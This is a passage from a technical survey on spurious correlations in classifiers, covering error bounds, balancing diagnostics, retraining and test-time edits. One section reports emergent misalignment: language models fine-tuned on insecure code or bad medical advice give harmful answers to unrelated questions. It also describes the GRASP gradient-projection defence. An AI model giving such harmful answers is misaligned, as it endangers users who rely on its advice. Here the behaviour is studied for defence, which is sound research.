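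error on valid edits ≤ (e + ε₁) + max (c + ε₂) / (1 − δ),

where e is the measured error on the originals, c is the measured rate of changed predictions for one type of edit, and the maximum is over all types. The upper limit for δ comes from an audit of a random sample of accepted edits.

Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of the originals and two types of edit each change 1.5% of its predictions. With 5,000 images per estimate and 95% confidence overall, ε₁ is 2.0 points and ε₂ is 2.2 points. If an audit of 80 edits of each type finds no bad ones, δ is at most about 6%. The bound is then 7.9%, and more than half of it is allowance for sampling error. Halving that allowance would take four times as many images.

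The real bounds were similarly loose. On the bird photographs, they ranged from 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound held in all 20 combinations of model and edit type. On the cat and dog images, the bound averaged 40%, compared with a measured error of 27%.

It also leaves out several of the cases that matter most:

- **Cues without an edit.** The bound says nothing about a cue that nobody has thought of or knows how to change.
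- **Reversed cues.** A random edit leaves a two-valued cue unchanged about half the time. Among images whose cue it does reverse, the rate of changed predictions can be about twice the measured rate.
- **Combinations.** The bound covers a mixture of images with one edit each, but not images with several edits at once.
- **Selective validators.** The derivation assumes that images with valid, accepted edits are typical of the data. If a validator accepted edits only for images the model already got wrong, and the edits never changed its predictions, the true error would be 100% and the bound could still be low.

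The bound must also be computed from new images, because reusing images that were used to find the cues or train the model voids its guarantee.

A bound calculated only from ordinary labelled data cannot cover the reversed groups, because the same data can fit two possible worlds in which the core feature and the cue swap roles. On images where the two features disagree, the correct label in one world is the opposite of the correct label in the other, so any classifier's accuracy on these images is 50% or less in at least one world.

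### Working out which condition failed

If balancing leaves a large gap between groups, the reason could be an entangled feature, a second hidden factor or a network that never learned a usable version of the core feature. Schrouff and colleagues suggest telling these apart by trying other remedies and comparing the results:

| Result | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing closes the gap | The conditions for balancing hold | None needed |
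| Pretraining closes the remaining gap | The representation was poor | Keep the pretrained network |
| A penalty raises worst-group accuracy, and overall accuracy levels off | A feature is entangled | Keep the penalty |
| A penalty sharply lowers worst-group accuracy | A second factor is at work | Drop the penalty and balance on more attributes |

The training penalty compares examples that have the same label but different values of the spurious attribute. It grows with the distance between the model's output distributions for those values, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), so training pushes the distributions together.

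The penalty helps with an entangled feature, as in the earlier example where E = OR(Y, Z) and the core feature is right 60% of the time. The best classifier on balanced data uses only E and misclassifies every example in one group. When Y = 0, E equals Z, so any prediction that depends on E also depends on Z, and a strong enough penalty prevents the model from using E. The model can still use the core feature, because that feature's distribution given Y doesn't depend on Z. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 60%, but average accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

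The same thing happened with the modified digits whose colour depended on both the label and the attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with balancing alone and improved markedly at medium strengths of the penalty. Accuracy on the neutral test set also came close to accuracy on the training distribution.

The penalty failed when the digit images had a second factor, a green cross whose position still predicted the label after balancing. The model trained with the penalty stayed accurate on data like the training set, but its worst-group accuracy on neutral data fell to about chance. Schrouff and colleagues think it relied entirely on the cross. This fits the results, because the cross's position is random in the neutral images, so a model that used only the cross would score about 50% in every group. It is less clear why the model stopped using the digit, since the penalty does not discourage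 that.

When the features cause the label, as in predicting whether readers will find a review helpful, the recommended penalty makes predictions independent of the attribute overall, without separating examples by label. It should be used without balancing the data first. In the earlier example of two review websites, balancing made well-written reviews more common on one site, so forcing predictions to have the same distribution on both sites would discourage the model from using writing quality. In the Amazon review experiment, medium to strong penalties on the original data kept accuracy almost constant however strongly the added cue predicted the label. On balanced data, accuracy was less stable with medium penalties and lower overall.

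### The diagnosis on CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues applied these steps to predicting hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the cue. The last column is the difference in predictions between men and women with the same hair colour.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Probe accuracy for gender | Gap between genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 24.3 points |
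| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 12.5 points |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 11.1 points |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 63.0% | 0.1 points |

Balancing helped a lot but left a gap. Pretraining improved accuracy but did not much reduce the difference between genders, so a poor representation was probably not the main problem. The penalty more than halved worst-group accuracy, which suggested a second factor. The researchers found no other attribute strongly correlated with hair colour in the balanced data, but note that many small effects might combine. They propose balancing on all the recorded attributes next.

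The evidence for a second factor is only suggestive. Worst-group accuracy under the penalty had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs. The other figures in that row also fit a model that rarely predicts blond hair for anyone. Such a model treats men and women almost equally and still has high overall accuracy, because most people in the test set are not blond. The theory predicts this kind of collapse when there is a second factor, but an overly strong penalty could have the same effect. Trying a range of penalty strengths and checking accuracy in each group would help distinguish the two explanations.

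### Retraining on features the network already has

When the network has learned the core feature but gives the cue too much weight, refitting the last layer may be enough. Alavi compared this with retraining the whole network on the same kind of edited images. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
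| Birds with two cues | Pretrained | 66.5% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds | Pretrained | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.0% |
| UrbanCars | Pretrained | 20.0% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Cats and dogs with four cues | Trained from scratch | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.3% |

On the pretrained networks, retraining only the last layer brought most of the gain in a fraction of the computing time. On the network trained from scratch, it helped little, and Alavi concludes that this network had never learned to represent the animal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the cat and dog images were also smaller and had more cues. Still, last-layer retraining is quick enough to serve as a test. If it fails on data in which the cue is random, the features probably need to change.

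The core feature may also be present in earlier layers but missing from the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) collects the features from all layers and fits a linear classifier to them, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. It then keeps the features with the largest weights and fits a new classifier to those. Both steps use held-out data with groups of equal size, which requires labels for the cue.

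Worst-group accuracy was higher than with last-layer retraining on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on HAM10000, a collection of skin images (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). The HAM10000 gain is uncertain because accuracy varied by about as much between runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so earlier layers seem to add only a little on these datasets.

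### Editing the input at test time

Someone who cannot retrain a model can edit its inputs instead. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make one version of each test text for every value of the cue, query the model on each, and average the predicted probabilities. This requires knowing the cue and all its values, and being able to change the cue without changing anything else in the text.

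The simplest version weights all the predictions equally. If the core content and the cue are independent given the label, setting the cue to a value s shifts the model's log-odds by

λ(s) = ln[P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)],

which is the same for every text. Equal weights therefore rank the texts exactly as the best predictor that ignores the cue would, but they can distort the probabilities. Suppose a two-valued cue is right 95% of the time and the core content gives label 1 a probability of 62%. The model then predicts 97% with one value of the cue and 8% with the other. The average is 52%, which is on the correct side of one half but too uncertain.

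The ideal weight for each version is the probability of its cue value given the core content in the training data. The researchers estimate this weight from the probability that the language model assigns to the edited text.

They fine-tuned six models on two tasks with a cue that was right 95% of the time, then reversed the cue in the test data. One task was to grade solutions to mathematics problems, with a statement of the user's opinion as the cue. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals in biographies, with gender as the cue. The results for models trained to predict both the text and the label were:

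| Method | Mathematics, AUC | Calibration error | Occupation, AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.894 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Edits, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.153 | 0.913 | 0.176 |
| Edits, estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.930 | 0.051 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.132 | 0.938 | 0.067 |

Test-time edits worked about as well as balanced training here. The estimated weights were less reliable when the models had learned to predict only the label, with an AUC of 0.814 on occupation, compared with 0.945 for equal weights. Matton and colleagues therefore use estimated weights only if checks on unlabelled test data suggest the weights are reliable. Without fine-tuning, equal weights raised the AUC from 0.113 to 0.609 on mathematics but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupation.

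The mathematics cue was unusually easy to edit because the researchers had inserted the opinion as a separate sentence. An entangled cue would cause the same difficulties here as in editing training data, and the extra queries mean that every prediction takes more compute.

### Blocking a direction learned in fine-tuning

Sometimes every training example has the same unwanted property, so reweighting cannot help. An example is *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Egan and colleagues' defence against subliminal learning removes a direction from the finished weights. A related method, GRASP, by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, uses the weights of one fine-tuned model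 to guide the training of another:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, the small addition to the weights described earlier.
2. For each weight matrix that LoRA changes, find the pair of unit vectors u and v that accounts for the largest part of the change.
3. Discard this model and start again from the original one. At every training step, remove the component of each gradient g along that direction, replacing g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

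The second model can still use anything the original model learned along this direction, but the fine-tuning data can add little to it. No one has to label the unwanted property.

The method assumes that the property shifts the weights in the same direction in every example, that the real task is varied enough to spread its effect over many directions, and that the property's effect is much stronger than the task's average effect. A subtle cue violates the last assumption, and many unrelated cues violate the first. If the task causes the largest shift, the method would stop the model from learning part of the task.

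| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary → GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 59.1% → 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.5% → 0.6% misaligned answers | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning financial posts | 13.7 → 6.1 points of rightward drift | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

The first two task scores measure how well a model learned the harmful task. The 59.1% includes incoherent answers; without them, the figure fell from 4.0% to zero. In the financial experiment, the original model scored 1.69 for the content of its advice, so both fine-tuned models did worse at the task than it did. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets on which their assumptions were plausible, and they recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to block it.

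### Collecting data in which the cue varies

New data can supply the side information needed to distinguish a core feature from a spurious one, which none of these methods can recover from a fixed dataset. The new examples should come from settings where the cue relates differently to the label.

Targeted collection is also much more efficient. In UrbanCars, only 20 of the 8,000 training images conflict with both cues. Finding 500 more by random sampling would take about 200,000 images, while someone could collect them directly by photographing trucks in cities and sedans in the countryside. This needs care, since Compton and colleagues found that adding data from a second hospital can create a new shortcut when the disease is more common there.

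For necessary features such as negation, the priority is to find more of the constructions that are rare in a model's training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that larger language models may also help, because these models encounter more of those constructions in pretraining and can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt instead of a biased training set.

At least one of the new settings should be kept for testing only. A drop in accuracy there can reveal that the model relies on a cue nobody has identified, provided the cue behaves differently in that setting.
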